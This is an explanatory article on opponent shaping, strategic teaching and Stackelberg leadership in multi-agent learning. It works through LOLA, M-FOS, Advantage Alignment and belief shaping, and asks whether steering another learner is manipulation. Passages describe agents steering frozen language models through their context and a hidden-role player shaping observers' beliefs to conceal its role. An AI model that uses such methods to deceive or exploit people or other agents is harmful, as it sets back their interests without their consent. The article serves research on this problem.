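# Whether Shaping How Another Agent Learns Is Manipulation

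## Learning agents and the question of steering them

A learning agent changes how it acts in response to results. Examples include a pricing program that raises a price after a good week and a person who stops lending books to a friend who never returns them. When two such agents interact repeatedly, each learns partly from what the other does. An agent that knows or can guess how the other learns can then act in ways meant to influence that learning. Machine-learning researchers call this *opponent shaping*, although the "opponent" is often a partner. Economists call a closely related practice *strategic teaching*, and writers in both fields have described such behavior as manipulation.

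The *learner* is the agent whose behaviour changes, and the *shaper* is the agent that acts partly to cause those changes. The question is when a shaper is simply playing well and when it is manipulating the learner.

### Repeated games

Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a *payoff* for each player, a number measuring how good an outcome is for them. A *strategy* is a complete plan for choosing actions, and it may involve chance, such as cooperating with 70% probability. In a *repeated game*, the same players meet round after round, and a strategy can make each action depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

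The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each choose whether to *cooperate* with the other by keeping quiet or to *defect* by betraying. In the version that opens the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, two who keep quiet serve one year each, two who betray serve two years each, and a lone betrayer walks free while the other serves three. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, set the payoffs at minus one for each year, and several later teams kept the same table (the row player's payoff comes first):

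| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each of these payoffs is −3, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if the player itself defects. So cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

In a single round, defecting scores 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both players would prefer −1 to −2, but neither can bring that about alone.

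Repeating the game changes this only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, both will defect in the last round whatever happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Without a known last round, there are infinitely many equilibria. One is for both players to always defect, which gives each of them −2 a round. Another is for both to play *tit-for-tat*, which Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made famous. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players get −1 a round each. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values the next round more than half as much as the present one.

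*Equilibrium selection* is the problem of which of these outcomes play settles on, and the players may favor different ones. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models on the game of chicken, where each player either swerves or drives straight on. With no shaper present, every run ended in one of two equilibria, in which one player drives on and gets about 3 a round while the other swerves and gets about 1. Neither player gains by changing its move alone, but each does much better in the equilibrium where it drives on.

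### How a learner learns

An *update rule* is the procedure by which a learner turns past play and payoffs into its next strategy. The strategy can be written as a list of numbers. Foerster and colleagues gave each player a memory of one round, so five probabilities fully describe its strategy: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. In tit-for-tat, the probability is 1 in the first round and after the two results in which the other player cooperated, and 0 after the other two.

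A *naive learner* tries to improve its own payoff while treating the other player as fixed, usually through gradient ascent. For each number that defines its strategy, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower its total payoff against the other player's current strategy. It then moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the payoff, with larger steps for the numbers that affect the payoff most, and repeats. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes such learners as treating other agents as part of the environment and static between episodes, where an episode is one complete repeated game. This assumption is false whenever the other player is also learning.

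Pairs of naive learners do badly at the prisoner's dilemma. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, they finished at an average of −1.98 a round, which is almost unbroken mutual defection. The sum above suggests why. Cooperating lowers a player's score by 1 at once and raises it by 2 only if it brings the other player to cooperate in the next round. It is therefore worthwhile only when it raises the chance of that by more than 50 percentage points (slightly more for a player who discounts the future). Strategies that start at random seldom react so strongly, so both learners score better by defecting. As they defect more, they give each other less and less reason to stop.

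A *no-regret learner* meets a different standard. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines regret as the average gap per round between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. For a no-regret learner, this gap shrinks to zero however the other side behaves. One such learner uses exponential weights, a rule that plays each action with a probability that grows with the payoff the action would have earned so far. With two actions and a spread of 3 points between the best and worst payoffs, as in the prisoner's dilemma, Hartline's upper bound on expected regret is about 0.05 a round after 10,000 rounds.

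Such rules must choose partly at random. Hartline considers a learner that always plays whichever of two actions has earned more so far. An adversary who knows this can assign a payoff of 0 to the action the learner is about to take and 1 to the other in every round. The learner earns nothing, while playing either action in every round would have earned about half the maximum. The same strategy works against any deterministic rule, because an adversary who knows the rule can predict the learner's next action.

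The no-regret guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The hindsight comparison holds the other player's moves fixed, ignoring how that player would have reacted to different treatment. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting would have earned 1 more in every round where the learner cooperated. Its regret is therefore the share of rounds in which it cooperated, so a no-regret learner must end up almost never cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, it then earns about −2 a round, whereas steady cooperation would have earned −1.

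A program can also learn without changing its stored parameters. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, against a wide range of opponents. Even with its parameters frozen, a trained model could identify what sort of player it faced and move to the best reply within a single 100-round game. Weis and colleagues treat this as learning on a faster timescale, and they found that a second agent could steer it much as it could steer a naive learner.

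### Three ways to affect another player

OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) explains shaping with two agents, Alice and Bob, and the following example uses the same names. Suppose Bob is a naive learner who currently cooperates 60% of the time after Alice cooperates and 20% of the time after she defects.

Alice can respond to Bob's present strategy. If she cooperates, the chance that he cooperates next round rises by 0.4, which adds 0.8 to her expected payoff in that round but lowers her payoff now by 1. So her best reply is always to defect, which gives her −1.6 a round as long as Bob's strategy doesn't change. Lu and colleagues observe that much research on *opponent modelling* only estimates what the other player is doing and looks for a good reply. Foerster and colleagues group with this research an earlier method that predicted the other player's next update and best-responded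 to the prediction. An agent using that method anticipates the update but doesn't try to alter it.

Alice can also influence Bob's next move without changing his strategy, because his strategy responds to what she did in the previous round. If Bob had reciprocated more, cooperating nine times in ten after she cooperated and once in ten after she defected, Alice would have done better to cooperate, just to get cooperation back. Promises of reward and threats of retaliation work this way, even on a player who never learns.

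Alice can instead influence how Bob's strategy changes. If she always defects, Bob gains nothing by cooperating, so his updates make him cooperate less, and both players' payoffs fall to −2. If she plays tit-for-tat, she averages −1.67 over a long run of rounds against Bob's current strategy, slightly worse than the −1.6 she would get by defecting. But cooperating now loses Bob 1 in that round and gains him 2 in the next, when Alice copies him. Every update that raises his payoff therefore also makes him cooperate more, and both players' payoffs climb towards −1.

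Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, separate the last two kinds of influence by the memory each requires. An agent can reward and punish moves using only *history*, the record of the current episode. A learner's updates show up in *context*, the record across episodes, and the researchers found in experiments that a shaper needs both. The distinction is less clear for a learner that adapts within a single game, like the models of Weis and colleagues, because it both reacts and learns during that game.

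The dispute about manipulation concerns the third kind of influence, in which Alice steers Bob's updates using only her own moves. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) distinguishes this from steering by side payments, which requires an authority over the learner's payoffs that an ordinary player does not have.

### Shaping, teaching or manipulating

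Researchers described this work in different terms from early on. Foerster and colleagues, whose method LOLA started this line of work in machine learning, wrote of "shaping" another agent's learning, but in their closing pages they called LOLA "a way to exploit a naive learner". OpenAI, announcing the same method, stressed strategies that were "self-interested yet collaborative" and compared them with the way people find arrangements that suit everyone. By 2020, Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, summed up the field's subject as "the manipulation of the learning of counterpart agents". Khan and colleagues defined shaping itself as "acting to manipulate the coplayer's learning dynamics".

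Economists' usage was equally mixed. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* models a population of adaptive players, who respond only to their own experience, and sophisticated players, who forecast what others will do and may teach them. Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, writes that a strategic teacher "can manipulate the learning opponent".

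Not all of these writers use "manipulate" as an accusation. Khan and colleagues seem to use it roughly in the engineer's sense of operating something. The word also has a technical meaning in the theory of learning in games. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) calls learners non-manipulable if an opponent gains nothing in the long run from varying its play over time instead of committing to one fixed mixture of actions. This definition doesn't involve harm or deceit. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) uses the word in a sense closer to the everyday one. Its "manipulative" player uses private knowledge of a no-regret learner's rewards to draw play towards an outcome the player prefers, and the learner "can be misled".

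The substantive disagreement about shaping assumes that the learner has goals, or its owner has interests, that can be served or set back. On one view, shaping is ordinary strategy between self-interested players. Bob's updates depend on what Alice does, so she cannot play without affecting them, even if she ignores the effect. She tells no lies, leaves his payoffs and update rule alone, and makes only moves that the game allows. Bob is also trying to get the most out of her. Naive learners left to themselves tend to end up in mutual defection, and Garcia Segura and colleagues count avoiding such outcomes among the benefits of shaping.

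The opposing view is that Alice treats Bob's learning as a mechanism to operate. She arranges his experience so that his own learning rule takes him where she wants, rather than offering him a bargain he could weigh and refuse. His rule treats her as fixed, so it cannot account for the possibility that she is doing this. The outcome may be bad for him. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that an agent can use these same techniques for unilateral advantage, and add that learners could be vulnerable even to opponents that have no knowledge of them or control over them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes M-FOS, a later shaping method, as a case study.

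Both views have awkward consequences. The defence that Alice only makes legal moves would also excuse her if she coaxed Bob into cooperating and then defected on him. If influencing Bob through his learning mechanism is enough to condemn her, then her tit-for-tat was manipulation too, even though it raised his payoff from −2 to nearly −1. The verdict also depends a good deal on the *baseline*, the payoff Bob would have had if Alice had not shaped him. If he ends at −1.5, he has done better than under the mutual defection that two naive learners reach, but worse than under steady cooperation.

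It also matters who chose Bob's rule. Clifton and Riché distinguish the *base game*, which the agents play, from the *learning game*, in which the people or firms they act for choose the agents' learning algorithms. On this view, Bob's owner chose his naive rule and could have picked one that made Bob harder to steer. How far this excuses Alice presumably depends on what the owner knew about players like her and whether a better rule was available.

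## Opponent shaping: steering another agent's updates

Alice steered Bob with tit-for-tat, but a program in her place would first have to find that strategy by working out how changing its play now would alter the learner's strategy after the next update, or after the next hundred. The main methods for doing this differ in how far ahead they look and how much the shaper must know about the learner.

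### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues built LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, around a single predicted step. Write θ1 for the numbers that define the shaper's strategy and θ2 for those that define the learner's. Their payoffs, V1 and V2, each depend on both. A naive learner's next step is

Δθ2 = η ∇₂V2

Here the gradient ∇₂V2 lists how steeply V2 rises or falls with each number in θ2, and η is the learner's step size.

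A naive agent in the shaper's position would climb V1(θ1, θ2), treating θ2 as fixed. A LOLA agent climbs V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), its payoff after the learner has taken its next step. For small steps this is roughly

V1(θ1, θ2) + Δθ2 · ∇₂V1

The second part takes each of the learner's numbers and multiplies the distance it is about to move by what that movement is worth to the shaper. The shaper can influence this part, because the learner's slopes depend on what the shaper is doing. Differentiating with respect to θ1 gives the LOLA step:

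Δθ1 = δ ∇₁V1 + δη (∇₂V1)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V2

The first term is the ordinary naive step, with δ as the shaper's own step size. The second term does the shaping. Its first factor, ∇₂V1, measures how much the shaper would gain from a small rise in each of the learner's numbers. The other factor, ∇₁∇₂V2, is a table of mixed second derivatives, with one entry for each pairing of a shaper's number with a learner's number. Each entry measures how much a small rise in the shaper's number would change the slope the learner follows when it updates its own number. The product is largest for changes that push the learner's next step in the direction most valuable to the shaper. The term also grows with η, because a learner that takes longer steps moves further for the same change in slope.

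In a simplified repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bob cooperates with the same probability b in every round, whatever happened before. Alice cooperates with probability p after he cooperates and q after he defects. Cooperating costs Bob 1 and raises the probability that Alice cooperates in the next round by p − q. Her cooperation is worth 2 to him, so over many rounds the slope of his average payoff per round in b is 2(p − q) − 1.

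Suppose p, q and b all start at 0.5. Bob's slope is −1, so he is about to cooperate less. Alice's own slopes are −0.5 for both p and q, so a naive Alice would lower both equally. But a unit of b is worth 2 to her, and each unit of p adds 2 to Bob's slope, while each unit of q subtracts 2. With η at 0.5, the shaping term adds 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2 to her slope for p and subtracts 2 from her slope for q. Her slopes are now +1.5 for p and −2.5 for q, which move her towards tit-for-tat. Pairs of LOLA agents usually ended up playing tit-for-tat in Foerster and colleagues' experiments.

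Foerster and colleagues deliberately omit one term from the derivative. The factor ∇₂V1 also depends on θ1, so differentiating it too would add a term containing the mixed derivative of V1. An agent that predicted the learner's step and adjusted to it, without trying to change it, would get that same term, so omitting it leaves only the part that steers the learner's step.

To do this, the shaper needs the learner's current parameters and payoff function, and it must assume that the learner is naive and guess its step size. Without a formula for the payoffs, a LOLA agent can estimate the derivatives from sampled games, but it still needs the learner's parameters. Foerster and colleagues' last variant removes that requirement by fitting a model of the learner's strategy to its observed moves. The fit is rougher for neural networks, because many sets of parameters produce the same behaviour.

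LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. A second-order version assumes instead that the other agent uses LOLA. This requires third derivatives, and the other agent could respond by using a third-order version.

### The same updates with and without a victim

A game with one number per player makes it possible to follow the whole process by hand. Agent 1 sets x and the learner sets y. Their payoffs are

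V1 = y − x²/2

V2 = xy − y²/2 − cx

Agent 1 could be a music venue choosing how late to stay open, and the learner could be a bar next door choosing how much stock to buy. Staying open later costs the venue money but makes the bar's stock more profitable, and the venue gains from a well-stocked bar nearby. The constant c is the nuisance, such as noise, that each extra unit of opening time causes the bar.

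If both are naive, agent 1 considers only the direct effect of x on its own payoff. Its slope is −x, so it lowers x to 0. The learner's slope is x − y, so y follows x to 0, and both payoffs end at 0.

Now let agent 1 use LOLA with a look-ahead step of 0.5. A unit of y is worth 1 to it, so ∇₂V1 = 1. Each unit of x raises the learner's slope by 1, so the mixed derivative is also 1. The shaping term adds 0.5 × 1 × 1, and agent 1's slope becomes 0.5 − x. (The piece that LOLA drops is zero here, because a unit of y is worth the same to agent 1 whatever x is.) Agent 1 therefore raises x to 0.5, and y follows. If both players move half of their slope at each update, starting from the naive resting point, play goes like this:

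| Update | x | y | Agent 1's payoff | Learner's payoff, c = 0 | Learner's payoff, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.36 |
| In the end | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

Agent 1 takes a small loss at first and recovers it once the learner responds. The learner ends with 0.125 − 0.5c. Compared with the baseline of two naive learners, the learner gains 0.125 if c is 0 and loses 0.375 if c is 1.

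The columns for x and y are the same in both cases because the nuisance cx doesn't depend on y, so it never enters the learner's slope or the mixed derivative that LOLA uses. The learner's updates also don't reveal the harm, since each one improves its payoff for the current x even while the rise in x leaves the learner worse off overall.

Agent 1 could also fix x = 1 permanently instead of shaping gradually. The learner would settle at y = 1, with payoffs of 0.5 for agent 1 and 0.5 − c for the learner. No other fixed x would give agent 1 more, so 0.5 is its Stackelberg value. Stronger steering can leave the learner better off. At c = 0.4, the learner gets 0.1 when x is fixed at 1, but −0.075 under one-step shaping, which is below the naive baseline.

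So the mechanism alone can't settle the moral question. Someone who saw only the update rules and the moves couldn't tell a shaper that helps the learner from one that harms it. The two cases differ in the learner's payoffs, and perhaps in what agent 1 knew about them. A LOLA agent with exact payoff functions has access to V2 and could calculate the learner's loss, but its update rule doesn't use that figure.

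### Shaping by trial and error

LOLA looks ahead by only one update. In the game above, a learner with a step of 0.5 closes half the gap between y and x at each update, and the LOLA agent counts only the first of these updates. If it counted two, it would choose x = 0.75, and if it counted three, 0.875. Counting more updates quickly becomes impractical in larger games, because the agent has to differentiate through each one.

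Lu and colleagues avoid the calculus with Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS. "Model-free" means that the shaper has no built-in model of the learner's update rule. They treat a whole episode of the original game as one move in a longer *meta-game*, in which the shaper's move is its choice of strategy for the next episode. Training goes as follows:

1. Both players start with random strategies.
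2. They play an episode, and the shaper's payoff in that episode is its reward for one move of the meta-game.
3. The learner updates by its own rule, whatever that is.
4. The shaper's *meta-policy*, usually a neural network, takes in what the shaper can observe and outputs its strategy for the next episode.
5. After a fixed number of episodes (100 in the simple matrix games), a standard trial-and-error algorithm adjusts the meta-policy to raise the shaper's total payoff, and everything restarts from fresh random strategies.

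The meta-policy stays fixed during the 100 episodes, so the learner's changes are part of how the meta-game responds to the shaper's moves. A strategy that loses at first but more than makes up for it thirty updates later gets a high total score, so training can find it even if no one knows why it works.

In the x–y game, such a shaper's best strategy over 100 episodes can be calculated exactly, if each episode counts equally and the learner closes half the gap each time. Agent 1 should hold x very near 1 for most of the game, then lower it to 0.75, 0.5 and finally 0 in the last three episodes, when its choices have little or no effect on the learner's later play. In the last episode the learner is still at about y = 0.67 because earlier play led it to expect a higher x. Agent 1 gains 0.67, and the learner loses 0.22 even with c = 0. The learner still does far better over the whole game than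 under naive play, but the final withdrawal is a small version of coaxing Bob into cooperating and then defecting on him.

An M-FOS shaper doesn't need to see the learner's update rule or take its derivative, but it does need other information about the learner. In the matrix games, Lu and colleagues let it see the learner's current strategy before every move. In the Coin Game, where two players chase coins around a small grid, it saw only how past episodes had gone. In both cases it also needed extensive practice against learners of the same kind, restarted again and again, as a substitute for being told the rule. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the training they gave M-FOS to compare it with their own method, which comes to about 4.2 million learner lifetimes of 100 episodes each.

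Later shapers need less access during play. Khan and colleagues' method, SHAPER, replaces the two levels of M-FOS with one network whose memory carries over between episodes. Garcia Segura and colleagues do something similar for language models by writing a running count of past outcomes into the shaper's prompt. The learner updates its parameters after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updates only after five episodes.

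Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that M-FOS gives too much weight to the payoff in the current episode, which can obscure the shaping signal. Practical learners usually play many games in parallel and update once on the whole batch, so a single move by the shaper changes the update only slightly, but that change affects every later game. Their method, COALA-PG, credits each move with its effect on later payoffs across the whole batch. The shaper acts on its own long record of play, without seeing the learner's strategy or update rule.

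### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses neither the predicted update nor the meta-game. It assumes only that the other agent learns to maximise its own payoff, and that it chooses an action more often the more it expects to earn from it (in proportion to the exponential of the expected payoff).

Their method works with *advantages*. The advantage of an action is the difference between what an agent can expect after taking it and what it could expect on average from that point. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with positive advantages more likely. Duque and colleagues keep this procedure and replace the shaper's advantage A1 at round t with

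A\*(t) = A1(t) + βγ × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) A1(k)] × A2(t)

A2 is the learner's advantage, γ is the discount factor that makes distant rounds count for less, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets is a fading record of how well the interaction has gone for the shaper so far. Its sign and the sign of A2 decide which way the extra term pushes:

| | Move is good for the learner | Move is bad for the learner |
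|---|---|---|
| **Play has gone well for the shaper** | more likely | less likely |
| **Play has gone badly for the shaper** | less likely | more likely |

Suppose Alice's advantage was +1 in each of the last two rounds, with γ at 0.9 and β at 1. The bracketed sum is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for Alice and +1 for Bob, the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.71 = 1.04, so she becomes more likely to cooperate. If her advantage had been −1 in each of the last two rounds, the modified advantage would be −2.04.

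The formula follows from the second assumption. If Bob favours the actions that benefit him most, Alice can make an action more attractive to him by treating him well after he takes it. She wants to encourage the actions that went well for her. Multiplying her past advantages by his present one therefore leads her to reward him after he has benefited her and to withhold benefits after he has treated her badly.

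Advantage Alignment influences the learner in a different way from LOLA. In the x–y game, if the players update after every move, there are no earlier rounds to sum over, so the extra term disappears and agent 1 learns naively, whereas a LOLA agent still steers the other player's next update. Duque and colleagues also offer a proof that LOLA is a form of Advantage Alignment, but the proof seems to start from the wrong part of the derivative. It expands the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped, which is zero in the x–y game.

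To calculate A2, the shaper needs the learner's rewards, or a good estimate of them, but not the learner's parameters or any prediction of its next step. Knowing the rewards is still an advantage. When Duque and colleagues tested the method on a bargaining game in which players normally keep their valuations private, they made the valuations public, because their agent uses the other side's values and would otherwise have had "an unfair edge".

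The method scales more easily than LOLA because it needs no second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends it to more than two players by summing the same product over all the other players, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models. The method's results in the prisoner's dilemma are less certain. Duque and colleagues report strategies close to tit-for-tat. Lee and colleagues found no released code for that game and rebuilt the method themselves, but none of their six training runs reproduced the result.

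### Learners whose weights never change

These methods don't require the learner to store what it learns in its parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) states the general case, in which the learner has some internal state that affects how it acts and that changes depending on what the shaper does. The gradient of the shaper's payoff then has a direct part and a shaping part. The shaping part is the effect of the shaper's strategy on the learner's state, multiplied by the effect of a change in that state on the shaper's payoff. If the state is the learner's parameters and the change is a naive gradient step, the shaping part is the same as LOLA's.

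Sane and colleagues apply this to beliefs. In hidden-role games, such as the board game Avalon, each player tries to work out which side the others are on. An observer who follows Bayes' rule multiplies its belief in each role by the probability that someone in that role would have made the observed move. If it starts at 50% and sees a move that loyal players make 80% of the time and traitors 20%, it becomes 80% confident that the player is loyal. A traitor who knows this can make the move to appear loyal. The shaper estimates the observer's belief several moves ahead and favours moves that lead to beliefs that benefit it. Using the same method, it can learn to hide its role from enemies and to reveal it to allies, and it has no built-in preference for deceit.

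For a sequence model, the state is the *context*, the record of the current game that the model reads before each move. Freezing the weights fixes how the model responds to a given record, but the shaper's moves are part of that record, so they still change what the model does next.

In the x–y game the equivalence is exact. If a gradient learner starts at 0 and closes half the gap at each update, its y is always half the last x, plus a quarter of the one before, plus an eighth of the one before that, and so on. A frozen model that calculated this weighted average from its context would choose the same y every time, so Agent 1 could steer it in the same way and could not tell the two apart by their play.

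A trained model acquires such a rule because it can't do well in training without one. Weis and colleagues had their models play half of their training games against randomly drawn fixed strategies and half against other learning agents, with no label identifying the opponent. A model could do well only by inferring from the opponent's moves what it was facing and adapting. In the experiment where a second agent learned to steer a frozen model, the frozen model had trained only against the fixed strategies. That training was enough to make it adapt to its opponents, and the second agent exploited this using only the moves of the game.

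The effect of shaping can last longer when the learner updates its weights than when it is a frozen model learning from its context. Clearing the context removes the shaper's effect on a frozen model, but a change to the weights carries over into the learner's later games, possibly with other partners.

### What the shaper must know

The requirements fall into two groups: what the shaper must have while it plays, and what practice it needs beforehand.

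| Method | Needed during play | Practice beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Learner's parameters and payoffs; assumes a naive rule and a step size | None |
| LOLA with a fitted model | Learner's moves and payoffs; assumes a naive rule and a step size | None |
| M-FOS, matrix games | Learner's current strategy | Many restarted learners |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | Past play and both players' rewards | Many restarted learners |
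| SHAPER, COALA-PG | Past play | Many restarted learners |
| Advantage Alignment | Learner's rewards; assumes it favours actions that pay it better | None |
| Shaping a frozen sequence model | Moves in the current game | Many games against that model |
| Belief shaping | How players in each role tend to act; an estimate of what the observer sees | Training in the same game |
| DUOS | Own payoffs and past play | A mixed population of opponents |

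For DUOS, their own method, Lee and colleagues trained an update rule rather than a strategy. The rule is a small network that takes the shaper's last match as input and adjusts the shaper's chance of cooperating in each situation. They trained it against copies of itself, naive learners and a few fixed strategies. The reward was the shaper's payoff over a whole lifetime or, when the rule played a copy of itself, the average of the two players' payoffs. During play, the rule has no access to the learner's parameters, strategy, payoffs or update rule.

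A naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds by the end of its matches with DUOS. To check that shaping caused this, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final strategy from the start, and the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The cooperation therefore came from how DUOS changed its play over time. The shaping worked in small matrix games, but in the Coin Game, training produced a rule that amounted to ordinary learning with no shaping.

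Even so, secrecy may not protect a learner. Hiding its parameters and payoffs would defeat the original LOLA, but a shaper trained against similar learners may need only to observe its moves. The learner's owner may not know about that training.

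## Stackelberg leadership: committing first

A shaper can also steer a learner by choosing one strategy and never changing it, as agent 1 did when it fixed its opening time at x = 1 and let the bar adjust. Game theorists call this Stackelberg leadership, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 analysed markets where one firm moves before its rival. The player who chooses first is the *leader*, and the player who responds is the *follower*. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, require that the leader's commitment be irrevocable and that the follower observe it before choosing.

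A self-interested follower then plays its *best reply*, the strategy that earns it the most against what the leader has committed to. The leader can work this out in advance. For each strategy x that it could commit to, it finds the follower's best reply y\*(x), and it picks the x that leaves itself best off:

Stackelberg value = the maximum over x of V1(x, y\*(x))

The strategy x may be random, and randomizing can help the leader a lot. Suppose a tram company decides how often to check tickets. A ticket costs 2 and a check costs the company 1. A passenger caught without a ticket pays 10, of which the company keeps only the fare. If the company checked every trip, everyone would buy a ticket and the checks would be wasted, but if it never checked, nobody would buy one. Without commitment, the only equilibrium is for the company to check 20% of trips and for passengers to dodge the fare half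 the time, which earns the company an average of 1 a trip.

If the company commits to checking slightly more than 20% of trips, dodging costs slightly more than a ticket on average, so passengers always pay and the company keeps almost 1.8 a trip. Its Stackelberg value is 1.8. At exactly 20%, passengers are indifferent, and the definition of that value in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) settles such ties in the leader's favour. The passengers are no worse off than before, since they lose an average of 2 a trip either way.

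### Choosing the equilibrium

Often a leader doesn't need an unusual strategy like this one. The game already has several equilibria, and the commitment settles which one the players reach. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

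Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hare. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability q expects 4q from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so hare is the better choice when q is below 75%. Two hunters who both prefer stag can therefore end up with hares because neither is sure enough of the other. If one commits to hunting stag, the other can be certain of getting 4 from stag instead of 3 from hare, so both hunt stag and get 4.

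The second game is Chicken, with the payoffs that Lu and colleagues used:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Player goes straight** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the leader in Chicken commits to going straight, the follower can swerve and lose 1 or go straight and lose 100. The follower swerves, and the leader gets the equilibrium it prefers. In both Chicken and the stag hunt, the leader's commitment determines the follower's best reply. That reply gives the follower its favourite outcome in the stag hunt, but its worst outcome short of a crash in Chicken.

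### Leading a learner

A leader can commit to a strategy without announcing it, by playing it every round until the learner adapts. Hartline concludes that any reasonable learning algorithm will come to best respond to such a leader, so that both end up with their Stackelberg payoffs. For example, suppose a no-regret learner plays the stag hunt against a leader who always hunts stag. Each round in which the learner hunts hare adds 1 to its total regret, so its average regret can shrink to zero only if the share of rounds in which it hunts hare does too.

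The learner takes time to adapt, though, and the delay can hurt either player. Suppose the learner uses exponential weights, starts at even odds, and has the step size behind Hartline's regret bound for 10,000 rounds. Against a leader who always hunts stag, it will hunt hare in about 335 of those rounds. The leader averages 3.87 and the learner 3.97, and the learner never gets less than 3 in a round. In Chicken, the same learner will crash about 85 times into a leader who always goes straight. The crashes cut the leader's average from 1 to about 0.14. The learner averages −1.85, and nearly half of that loss comes from the crashes rather than from giving way. A learner that took larger steps would give way sooner, so the leader would lose less by committing, but the learner would also avoid most of the damage.

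Garcia Segura and colleagues found a similar contrast with language models. In their stag hunt, two hare hunters get only 1 each. Two naive learners settled on hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30, but when one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. In their version of Chicken, two naive learners averaged 2 each, because each player won about half the runs. A shaper got 2.98 and held the learner to 1.01. Early in training, the shaper sharply cut how often it swerved, which is roughly what a leader would do, although the shaper could still change course.

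Some of these learners lost more than the average of 2 suggests. The starting habits of two ordinary learners strongly affected which equilibrium they reached. In one control experiment, a learner facing another ordinary learner (with a running count of past moves in its prompt) won every time and averaged 3. Against a shaper, a learner with the same starting habits averaged only about 1.

### Whether the follower gains or loses

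Being able to commit seldom hurts the leader, at least on paper. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who can commit to random strategies does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the same game with simultaneous moves. Roughly, it can always commit to the strategy it would have played in its favourite equilibrium, and the follower then has no reason to depart from its own part in it. (Ties need more care.)

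The follower has no such guarantee. In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2010) studied markets with two identical firms and a single symmetric equilibrium, where a firm that responds optimally to its rival either always gains or always loses as the rival's choice increases. In such markets, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have if both firms had moved simultaneously.

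Two small markets illustrate the two cases. In the first, the firms choose how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they move at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one moves first, it produces 6 and earns 18, while the follower cuts back to 3 and earns 9. In the second market, the firms choose prices, and each sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they move at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one moves first, it raises its price to about 4.29, and the follower slightly undercuts it at 4.07. The leader then earns 32.1 and the follower 33.2. Both gains come from customers, who pay higher prices.

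| Game | Leader, without → with commitment | Follower, without → with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 |
| Ticket checks | 1 → 1.8 | −2 → −2 |
| Choosing prices | 32 → 32.1 | 32 → 33.2 |
| Choosing quantities | 16 → 18 | 16 → 9 |
| Chicken | −0.01 → 1 | −0.01 → −1 |

The baseline in each row is an equilibrium of the game without commitment. In the stag hunt baseline, both players hunt hare, and in the Chicken baseline, each player goes straight 1% of the time.

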